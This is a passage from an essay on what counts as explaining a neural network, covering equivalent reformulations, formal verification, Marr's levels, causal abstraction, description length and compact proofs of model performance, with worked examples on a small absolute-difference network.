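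Algebra has similar cases, where which of two equivalent forms is better depends on the question. The expressions x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 and (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) are equal for every x. A reader can see immediately from the factorised version that the value is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. The expanded version is more convenient for other questions, such as finding the value at x = 0, which is −6.

Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, develops the point with examples from physics. To predict how particles scatter, physicists add up a long series of terms. Brute-force calculation would show that a vast number of these terms contribute nothing. Feynman diagrams, which represent each term as a drawing made of lines, make that calculation unnecessary, because a physicist can ignore every term whose diagram is disconnected. In Hunt's view, the diagrams add no explanatory information,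 but they change what a physicist needs to know to give the explanation.

Hunt's general test is that a reformulation changes someone's understanding if it changes what they need to know, or what is enough for them to know, to present an explanation. Writing "V" for "5" throughout a calculation fails this test, and Hunt calls such changes trivial. The test also gives sensible results for networks. Reordering the hidden units is trivial in the same way, but recording s and d in place of h1 and h2 is more like using Feynman diagrams, because a reader who wants to know the output can ignore d.

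Hunt agrees that equivalent formulations provide the same explanation, which complicates applying Hunt's work to the argument. Hunt adopts the view that an explanation consists of facts about the world, whether or not anyone grasps them. The weights and architecture would then already contain the explanation of a network's outputs, and a restatement would add nothing to that explanation, though it could add understanding. People who ask for an explanation of a network generally want to understand it, so Hunt's examples still count against the argument in the sense that matters to them.

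Hunt argues mainly against the philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who holds that an account of scientific explanation covers everything important about understanding why something happens. A defender of that position could say that a new formulation only helps people understand the formulation itself. Hunt replies that people can grasp an explanation only through some representation of it, so a real difference in how they understand the explanation changes how they understand the thing explained. This seems right for the five-leaf tree, because a person who reads it can predict where the network will go wrong, and those predictions are about the network as much as the tree.

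A defender of the original argument can accept all this and still reply that, if the benefit of a restatement is easier inference, a restatement that doesn't make inference easier has no benefit. A tree with a million leaves doesn't make it easier. Reading one leaf per second without a break would take about 12 days, and by the end the reader would have forgotten most of them. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that to understand something is to compress information about it into a form the mind can use. By that standard the tree is worse than the original network, because it expands a few hundred weights into a million formulas.

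A person can still use the large tree to find out how the network handled one particular input, by following only 20 questions to a single formula. That formula shows exactly how the output would respond to small changes in the input. The tree is little help with questions about all inputs at once, such as whether the output is ever negative, which a reader could answer at a glance from the five-leaf tree. Exact restatements can therefore explain, so the argument's conclusion is too sweeping, but exactness doesn't guarantee that a restatement will help a reader.

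### Proving a property without naming the parts

Exact low-level descriptions can be useful even if nobody finds them readable, because computers handle long lists of cases more easily than people do. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a system has a certain property. For a network, the property usually has the form "if the input is within these limits, the output will be within those limits". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools. In one common task, a tool has to prove that an image classifier will keep its answer when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. In another, the network estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last, and the tool has to prove that the estimate stays in the expected range for certain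 sensor readings.

The small network can show how such a proof works. Suppose x and y are both between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A verifier starts by calculating limits for each unit. Since x − y is between −1 and 1, h1 is between 0 and 1, and the same is true of h2. Their sum is therefore at most 2, which is correct but not good enough. The verifier then splits the problem according to whether h1 is on:

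- If h1 is on, x is larger than y, so h2 is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1.
- If h1 is off, the output is h2, which is at most 1.

The property holds in both cases, so the proof is complete. At no point did it use the idea of an absolute difference.

This method is called branch and bound, and several of the leading tools use a version of it. The split is the same one that produces a decision tree, but a verifier doesn't have to visit every leaf. It can skip the rest of a branch once the calculated bounds are tight enough to settle the whole branch.

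Large networks are still hard to verify. The networks in the 2025 contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, so even the largest was far smaller than a large language model. For one set of tasks, the designers chose small vision transformers, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, because transformers are hard to verify. Kaulen and colleagues say that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem".

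A proof that a property holds may not show why it holds. The proof about the small network does show why, because it shows the reader that at most one hidden unit is on at a time and that neither can exceed 1. If a verifier needed 50,000 cases to prove a similar property of a larger network, the person using it would know that the property held but probably not why. Some researchers therefore treat the length of a proof as a measure of understanding.

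One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if the conditions changed, a kind of question that the philosopher James Woodward places at the centre of explanation. Suppose x and y could be anywhere between 0 and 7. Someone who followed the short proof can say at once that the output would be at most 7, but the user with 50,000 cases would have to run the verifier again. The 50,000-case proof is just as certain as the short one, so it may satisfy an engineer who needs a guarantee. Someone who wants to repair the network, or to guess how a similar one will behave, learns much less from it.

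Verification also requires human concepts for a network's inputs and outputs, though not for its internal parts. Someone has to know that certain inputs are sensor readings and that the output is a component's remaining life before they can decide which limits are worth proving. This is manageable when the inputs and outputs are physical measurements, but much harder for a language model, because a property such as "gives honest answers" has no obvious translation into limits on numbers.

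## What makes one description higher-level than another

A decision tree with a million leaves can restate a network exactly without helping most readers understand it. The usual remedy is a higher-level description. People use "higher-level" in at least three senses, and a description can be higher-level in one sense but not the others.

One description can be higher-level than another because it leaves out detail or uses a different vocabulary. The calendar program's call graph only left out detail, and renaming its functions only changed the vocabulary. A higher-level description can also address a different question. For example, "It computes the absolute difference" describes what the network does, while a list of steps describes how the network does it.

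### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr sorted descriptions by the question they answer. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues, who want interpretability researchers to adopt Marr's scheme, illustrates it with a cash register. The last column applies the same questions to the small network.

| Level | Question | Cash register | The small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do, and why? | It adds | It returns the absolute difference between x and y |
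| Algorithmic | By what steps, and with what representations? | With decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry | Measure how far each input exceeds the other, then add the results |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Mechanical parts or a silicon chip | h1, h2 and their weights |

A description at one level limits the possible descriptions at the others without fully determining them. A cash register could add in binary or in Roman numerals, and knowing its parts narrows down which methods it could use. Marr thought that the study of how birds fly should start with aerodynamics rather than the material of feathers.

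The bottom row fits neural networks less well than it fits cash registers. The same weights give the same outputs on any suitable computer, apart from rounding, so strictly speaking the chip is the hardware and the weights are software. Interpretability researchers usually treat units and weights as the implementation anyway, and they disagree about which level their work belongs to. He et al. put most of it at the implementation level and say the computational level remains relatively unexplored. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level, because it looks for a sequence of operations and ignores engineering details.

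Part of this disagreement is about aims and results. "These neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural" is a claim about implementation, while "The model finds the subject, works out its number and picks a verb to match" is a claim about an algorithm. A researcher could establish the first without the second. Neglecting the computational level also causes problems, and He and colleagues use deception as an example. The search for a circuit that makes a model deceive people depends partly on what would count as lying for an AI system, which is a computational question.

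A higher-level description isn't necessarily an explanation. Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a new description of what a language model does can settle how it is organised inside. One of their examples, "matrix multiplication", is a low-level description, but another, "next-token prediction" (a token is a word or part of a word), is about as high-level as a description of a language model can be. Both a model that has memorised its answers and one that works them out predict the next token, so that description can't be used to tell them apart.

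### Testing a description by intervention

"Next-token prediction" describes a network's task but not the steps between input and output. If a high-level description does include those steps, researchers can test that part of it by changing activations partway through a computation.

Finding a concept in a network's activations is weaker evidence. Researchers often train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A successful probe is evidence only that the activations carry information about that property. Millière and Buckner compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might manage it, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. On the view they adopt, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries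 information about the feature, affects the model's behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and can misrepresent the feature.

The standard intervention is called activation patching or an interchange intervention. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". They run the Germany prompt again but replace one component's activations with those stored from the France prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to choose its answer.

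The same procedure applies to the small network. Suppose someone describes the network as a two-step algorithm that first finds the signed difference, d = x − y, and then outputs |d|. Testing this description requires a rule for reading d from the activations. The rule d = h1 − h2 works because h1 − h2 always equals x − y. Take (3, 5) as the base input, whose run will be altered, and (9, 2) as the source of the copied values. The hidden values (h1, h2) are (0, 2) for the base, giving d = −2, and (7, 0) for the source, giving d = 7.

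If we copy both hidden values into the base run, they become (7, 0) and the network outputs 7. The algorithm predicts this, because setting d to 7 makes it output |7|. If we copy only h1, the hidden values become (7, 2) and the network outputs 9. Reading d from these values gives 7 − 2 = 5, so the algorithm wrongly predicts 5.

Copying both values works for every base and source, because any input leaves at least one of h1 and h2 at zero, and |h1 − h2| then equals h1 + h2. No input produces (7, 2). So the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every intervention that replaces the pair as a whole, but not of every intervention that replaces a single unit.

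A rival algorithm does better. Under this algorithm, the network has already computed the absolute difference, m, at the hidden layer and then passes it on unchanged. We read m from the hidden layer as m = h1 + h2.

| Copied from (9, 2) | Hidden values | Network's output | Prediction using d | Prediction using m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h1 and h2 | (7, 0) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
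| h1 only | (7, 2) | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| h2 only | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms differ in whether the network takes the absolute value before or after the hidden layer. Tests that copy the whole pair can never distinguish them. Copying h1 alone does, but a defender of the first algorithm could object that this puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own.

### Causal abstraction

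A high-level algorithm that passes such tests is called a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory of causal abstraction as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, and warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines what makes one description higher-level than another in terms of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value, usually from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at 7. Running the model means working out the value of every variable.

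Let L be the low-level model, in this case the network, and H the high-level algorithm. A function τ translates the values of L's variables into values for H's variables, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The general form of abstraction requires that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L_i is L under the intervention i. In words, a person who intervenes on the network and then translates the result must get the same values as a person who translates the intervention and then runs the algorithm.

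For the small network and the two-step algorithm, τ turns (x, y, h1, h2, output) into (x, y, h1 − h2, output). If the inputs are 3 and 5 and we fix the hidden pair at (7, 0), the network's values are (3, 5, 7, 0, 7), which τ turns into (3, 5, 7, 7). The matching intervention on the algorithm fixes d at 7, which also gives (3, 5, 7, 7). If we instead fix only h1 at 7, the network's values are (3, 5, 7, 2, 9), which τ turns into (3, 5, 5, 9). The algorithm with d fixed at 5 gives (3, 5, 5, 5), so the equation fails.

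Whether the algorithm counts as an abstraction therefore depends on which interventions ω covers. In a special case called constructive abstraction, a researcher assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. The definition then covers only interventions on whole groups, and the researcher can leave the translation undefined for values that no input produces. If h1 and h2 form the group for d, and the translation is undefined for pairs like (7, 2), the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the network. Someone who claims that a network implements an algorithm should also say which interventions the claim covers.

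A worked example in Geiger and colleagues contains two copies of the small network's hidden layer. The network in the example takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and must output whether the first two have the same relation as the last two, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Two of its hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Geiger and colleagues treat this pair of units as the answer to "are x1 and x2 the same?", which is yes when the units have equal values. So a pair of units like h1 and h2 can stand for a signed difference, an absolute difference or a yes-or-no answer, depending on what the later layers do with it and which interventions the researcher wants the description to cover.

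### Variables spread across many units

In trained networks, a high-level variable often doesn't correspond to a separate group of units. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network trained on the same matching task, in which researchers couldn't find sets of hidden units that behaved like the algorithm's variables. The researchers did find the variables after rotating the layer's activations (a change of basis). They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until interventions on the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

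We can intervene on the small network in a new basis, using the sum s and the difference d of its hidden values, which are 2 and −2 for the input (3, 5). Changing d to 7 while leaving s at 2 gives h1 = 4.5 and h2 = −2.5. The two-step algorithm predicts an output of 7, but the output is still 2. Changing s to 7 while leaving d at −2 gives h1 = 2.5 and h2 = 4.5, and the output becomes 7. A probe would easily find the signed difference d in this network, but changing d alone doesn't affect the output.

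### Matching any algorithm to any network

A change of basis is linear, meaning that it uses only weighted sums. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers can transform a layer's activations by any reversible function before looking for the algorithm's variables. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, on five assumptions:

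- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces unique activations in each layer, a complicated enough function can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from its activations and assigning whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After an intervention, it can set the activations to ones that produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this a form of extreme overfitting.

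The theorem doesn't apply to the small network, because the inputs (3, 5) and (4, 6) both produce the hidden values (0, 2). Nobody could recover x from those values, so an algorithm that still needs x at that stage doesn't fit the network. Larger networks may lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations for different inputs, if one ignores rounding.

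Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such functions in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order of the names and determines the answer. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and measured the share of interventions after which the model gave the output that the algorithm predicted. With nonlinear functions, this share reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, linear functions came close to a perfect score only at the end of training.

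A smaller network, trained on a version of the matching task, gave similar results. With random weights, it scored over 80% on a question with two possible answers. With linear functions, the algorithm's variables had seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. This pattern disappeared with nonlinear functions, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the researchers' choice of function.

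The functions didn't always succeed. One candidate algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item and works out the answer from there, scored about 50% with every kind of function. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear functions were too small for this algorithm. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the score was low when the test sentences used names missing from the training sentences.

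These results lead to the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who allow only linear functions may miss concepts that a network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any function, they can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use in any interesting sense. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols nonlinearly, so the risk of missing something is real for at least some networks. However, they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable that way.

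### Many explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also appear without elaborate nonlinear functions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to list every possible circuit and search extensively for interpretations.

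Two algorithms can both compute XOR but take different steps. The absolute-difference network computes XOR when x and y can only be 0 or 1. Its h1 is then 1 for "x and not y", its h2 is 1 for "y and not x", and its output is 1 if either of them is. Another algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1.

Méloux and colleagues searched their trained network for sets of units that behaved like the intermediate steps of either algorithm under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

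They also searched in the opposite order, starting with circuits. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates, which makes 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the same paper gives a count of 25 "unique abstractions" instead.)

The large totals probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if the only difference is a connection that has no effect, and a network could store the same value in two places. But the two XOR algorithms use different steps, and both scored perfectly on the intervention test.

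As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so it is unclear how far the problem extends, although researchers have also proposed rival accounts of networks that learn modular addition.

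Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether researchers need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might accept any explanation that lets them do that, but someone who wants to know which steps the network takes would not.

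### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues by separating the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains what the network does. Philosophers have faced a version of this problem since at least 1988, when Hilary Putnam argued that if implementation only requires a mapping between physical states and the states of a program, then far too many things implement far too many programs. Later philosophers tried to avoid this by requiring the mapping to preserve causal relations. The theorem suggests that this requirement isn't enough if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes.

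An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how strange an implementation can be. In the matching task, the natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. Their example is a circuit with two parts, one that checks whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Neither part holds the answer for the second pair, but it can be recovered because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts agree. With a suitable translation, the circuit therefore counts as implementing the natural algorithm. To change only the first pair's answer, though, a researcher would have to rewrite the rule for the part that computes the final answer.

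Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit uses the algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the translation to control the circuit in every way the algorithm describes. Many people would disagree, and Geiger and colleagues attribute their doubts to a feeling that the algorithm is a poor explanation. Someone who only wanted to explain a fixed set of inputs and outputs could hardly ask for more than this kind of control. But people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and not every implementation helps them predict that.

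Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes have the same relation as two faces. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided they can tell "up" from "down". If they fail, they may have learned something narrower. Geiger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks, and cite work in which linear methods for locating a model's internal variables helped predict how the model would handle altered versions of a task. They also expect short, general algorithms to be more useful for prediction, which makes description length relevant, meaning the number of bits needed to write a description down.

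The experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support, since their nonlinear functions failed on new names. They also show that the test has to be more demanding than an ordinary test on held-out data, because the same kind of function did well on new sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights.

Generalisation is less help in choosing between the two algorithms for the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs apart from small amounts of noise. Both algorithms give the right answer for all four, so a researcher would need other evidence, such as how the network changes with further training.

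### When two networks share an interpretation

If one network can have many interpretations, it is hard to tell whether two networks work in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest treating two interpretations as equivalent if every possible model that implements one also implements the other.

One method tests whether two networks share an interpretation without requiring anyone to say what the interpretations are. It creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour under study, which should leave the interpretation the same. It then tests whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Activations count as close if a linear function can approximately turn one set into the other. The score is 0 if a network's own variants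 are always closer, and near 1 if they are closer only about half the time, which suggests a shared interpretation.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy did little to distinguish them. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

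Sun and Toneva then looked at the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. On Sun and Toneva's measure of closeness, the average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds up, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion. However, two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and they are unsure why. Their measure is linear, so it could miss other kinds of similarity. They also relied on circuits that other researchers had already found for these models.

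Whether two networks share an interpretation also depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva point out that a circuit is always an interpretation of itself, although not a useful one. At that level, a network with different weights would have a different interpretation. At the other extreme, an interpretation could give only the relation between inputs and outputs, and every network with the same behaviour would share it. The small network and the program that squares x − y and takes the square root would share an interpretation of this kind, but they would not share one that mentions what h1 and h2 each measure.

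A higher-level description does not necessarily explain a network. It can be true of almost any language model, like "next-token prediction", or it can be one of several that fit the same network equally well, like the two XOR algorithms. It is more credible if its supporters say which interventions and translations they allow, and if it predicts results they didn't use to find it.

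## Whether a shorter or more predictive description is an explanation

Another test of explanation is how short a description is and how well someone can use it to predict what the network does, regardless of the description's level.

### Counting the bits

Researchers measure description length in bits (zeros and ones). For example, a network might add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, meaning that it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 99 and 50, the sum is 149 and the answer is 36. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs.

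A table with an answer for every pair of inputs completely describes the network's behaviour. Picking one answer out of 113 takes log2(113), or about 6.82 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "(a + b) mod 113" gives the same answers in 15 characters. At 8 bits per character, it takes 120 bits, about one seven-hundredth as many as the table.

A trained network may not follow the rule perfectly. The minimum description length principle allows for this by adding two costs:

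total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the length of the model, which here is the rule. L(D | M) is the length of the corrections that turn the rule's predictions into the actual data, D. Suppose the network breaks the rule for 20 pairs. Each correction takes about 13.6 bits to identify the pair and another 6.8 to give the network's actual answer. The 20 corrections add about 410 bits, which brings the total for the rule and its corrections to 530. The rule would stop saving space only if the network broke it for about 4,250 pairs, a third of the table.

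These figures apply to a reader who knows what "mod" means. Anyone else would also need a definition, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measure an explanation's length relative to a background theory. A description is often short because it uses concepts the reader already has, so the length test relies on outside knowledge too.

Like "absolute difference", the rule leaves out how the network gets its answers. To explain a mechanism, a short description has to predict more than outputs.

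### Compressing a network part by part

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of description length to a network's parts. It represents a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with the function each box computes. An explanation gives each box a description in human terms, which must match the one a person would get by looking at what the box computes. In the small network that computes the absolute difference between x and y, h2 is ReLU(y − x), so "how far y exceeds x" is an acceptable description of h2 and "car detector" is not.

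The descriptions must also preserve the network's structure, so that combining them the way the wires combine the boxes gives a description of the whole network. In the small network, the descriptions of h1, h2 and their sum combine into "how far apart x and y are".

Gauderis and colleagues rate explanations on two measures:

- Faithfulness is how closely someone could reconstruct each box's function from its description. "A mathematical function" is a true description of every box, but nobody could reconstruct anything from it.
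- Complexity is the length of the explanation in bits.

They look for the least complex explanation that keeps the reconstruction error below a chosen limit.

The complexity of an explanation is hard to measure because it depends partly on who is reading it. Gauderis and colleagues therefore use an upper limit with two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the diagram and the boxes' functions. Interpretation complexity is the difficulty of matching those functions to human concepts. A "compressive refinement" is a redrawing of the diagram that lowers its representation complexity without changing what the network computes.

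Their example is a classifier that turns 64 input numbers into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

| Diagram | Weights | Boxes and wires | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box computes all four scores | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| A shared box feeds an animal box and a colour box | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| The colour box no longer uses the shared box | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

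The last diagram is the shortest and also the easiest to explain, because animals and colours now have separate paths. But all the boxes are linear, so a researcher could merge the formerly shared box and the animal box into one box with 64 weights. This would cut the total to 1,136 bits, so the same measure of length would favour it. The scores would be the same, but the diagram would no longer include the four numbers that the network computes on the way to the animal scores. The researcher can rule out this merger by requiring every new part to match an old one.

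Gauderis and colleagues accept that a shorter diagram can be harder to interpret. Their "parsimony criterion" is that a refinement improves an explanation only if it reduces representation complexity at least as much as it increases interpretation complexity. They give two reasons to expect refinements to meet this criterion often. One is a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned explanatory knowledge. The other is a mathematical result suggesting that the functions networks learn can be split into a manageable number of small functions, each with few inputs.

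Gauderis and colleagues also prove that if the code for writing down diagrams always gives shorter lengths to the ones that are easier for people to interpret, every compressive refinement leads to a more concise explanation. This is correct, but it assumes most of what a sceptic would question. The hard part is finding such a code, and they note that the one in their example does not qualify. They add that the proof doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a network has no simple interpretation, a search that uses the right code should fail to find a shorter diagram.

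### The zip file and the training script

A zip program can shrink a file of weights without losing any information. Anyone with the zip file can restore the network and compute its output for any input. The zip file is shorter than the original and allows perfect prediction, but nobody would call it an explanation.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, reply that all compression depends on some kind of structure, so the question is "the structure of what?" A zip program looks for repeated strings and gives common symbols shorter codes. These patterns are real, and other researchers have used a standard file compressor to generate crude new data, but the patterns are in the file and may have little to do with what the file is about.

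The main example is Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand. The shorthand might work for other catalogues in the same notation, but only Kepler's laws help anyone predict where Venus will be. In Queloz and Beckmann's view, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related. The model makes the subject more predictable, and people don't need to store what they can predict, so compression is a by-product of understanding rather than understanding itself.

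Queloz and Beckmann also give an example from logic. A single operation, A ↑ B, which means "not both A and B", can be used to define "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives. This leaves only one symbol to learn, so L(M) falls, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), so L(D | M) rises. They think having fewer symbols isn't worth the longer formulas in everyday reasoning, although the reduction was a real discovery about logic. An engineer could likewise rewrite a neural network as an enormous circuit made only of this operation, but that wouldn't make the network easier to follow.

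Their reply rules out the zip file as an explanation, but it gives up length as the test. If two descriptions can be equally short and only one of them explains, then explanation depends on something besides length. A researcher also has to judge whether a description captures structure in the network's computation or only in the file. Some cases are easy to judge even though they involve no human concepts. For instance, if a large matrix of weights is close to the product of two narrow ones, storing the narrow ones saves space, and a reader also learns that the layer passes on only a few independent quantities.

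A training script is a harder case than a zip file. For the modulo-113 network, a script could contain the architecture, the rule for generating examples, the training settings and the random seed. Running it would produce the same weights, apart from rounding differences between computers. A 3,000-character script would take 24,000 bits, far fewer than the table of answers. It also gives important information about where the network came from. But it doesn't show how the finished network adds, and anyone using it to predict an answer would first have to train the network.

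The length of a description in bits doesn't measure how much work it takes to use. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of human readers.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that counts computing steps. The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it works without trying every input.

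Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

To turn this explanation into proofs, they wrote programs that calculate a minimum accuracy from a network's weights, and proved that the network's true accuracy can't be lower. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the worst case, so a mistaken explanation leads to a weak guarantee but never a false one. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

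| Proof | Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Run all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Split the network into separate paths and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also use the explanation of how attention and copying work | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee drops by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and some of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Even where this pattern was clearest, it accounted for only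 about 40% of the variation.

A correct explanation can still yield a low guarantee. One part of the network is the product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues could approximate each with a much simpler one. The leftover errors were small, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible way they could combine, and this made the total error look far larger than it was. The only way they found to rule this out was to multiply the matrices in full, which is the work a short proof is supposed to avoid. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, this measure will underrate some good explanations.

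Two later studies applied the method to other networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described one layer of such networks only by running it on every possible input, which Yip and colleagues count as "zero understanding". They found that each neuron in the layer contributes roughly the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds these areas together. This let them calculate a limit on the layer's error in a number of steps proportional to its number of weights.

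Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their networks learned tasks such as combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had attributed different algorithms to such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and used it to write a proof that ran three times faster than brute force. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

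This is evidence that the new explanation is more complete, but the time saved is modest and more than half the networks fell short of the 95% guarantee. The older explanations might also have done better if their supporters had written the proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

### Whether running the network counts as understanding it

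Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or improving its design.

A person who runs the network can predict its output perfectly for any input. Whether they meet the definition depends on what counts as knowledge about mechanisms. They have the weights and the architecture, but they could do this without ever looking at a single weight. Sharkey and colleagues presumably want more than this, because they describe reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposals. These steps would be unnecessary if having the weights were enough.

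The reference to practical goals doesn't exclude this person either, since people can improve a network by trial and error without knowing how it works. Compact proofs offer a clearer answer. The baseline an explanation has to beat is the brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input. Running every input is possible when there are 16.8 million of them but not when they are all the texts someone could give a language model, so a person who can only run the model can't establish that it never produces a certain kind of answer.

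The definition also excludes someone who knows only the rule "(a + b) mod 113". They can predict the network's answers faster than the person who runs it, but they know nothing about its mechanism. This matters if someone changes the network, for example by deleting h2 from the small one. Someone who knows only that the small network computes the absolute difference can't predict the result, and someone who can only run the network has to try inputs one at a time. Someone who knows what h1 and h2 measure can predict that the output will still be right when x is at least as large as y, and will be zero otherwise.

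### A longer list of virtues

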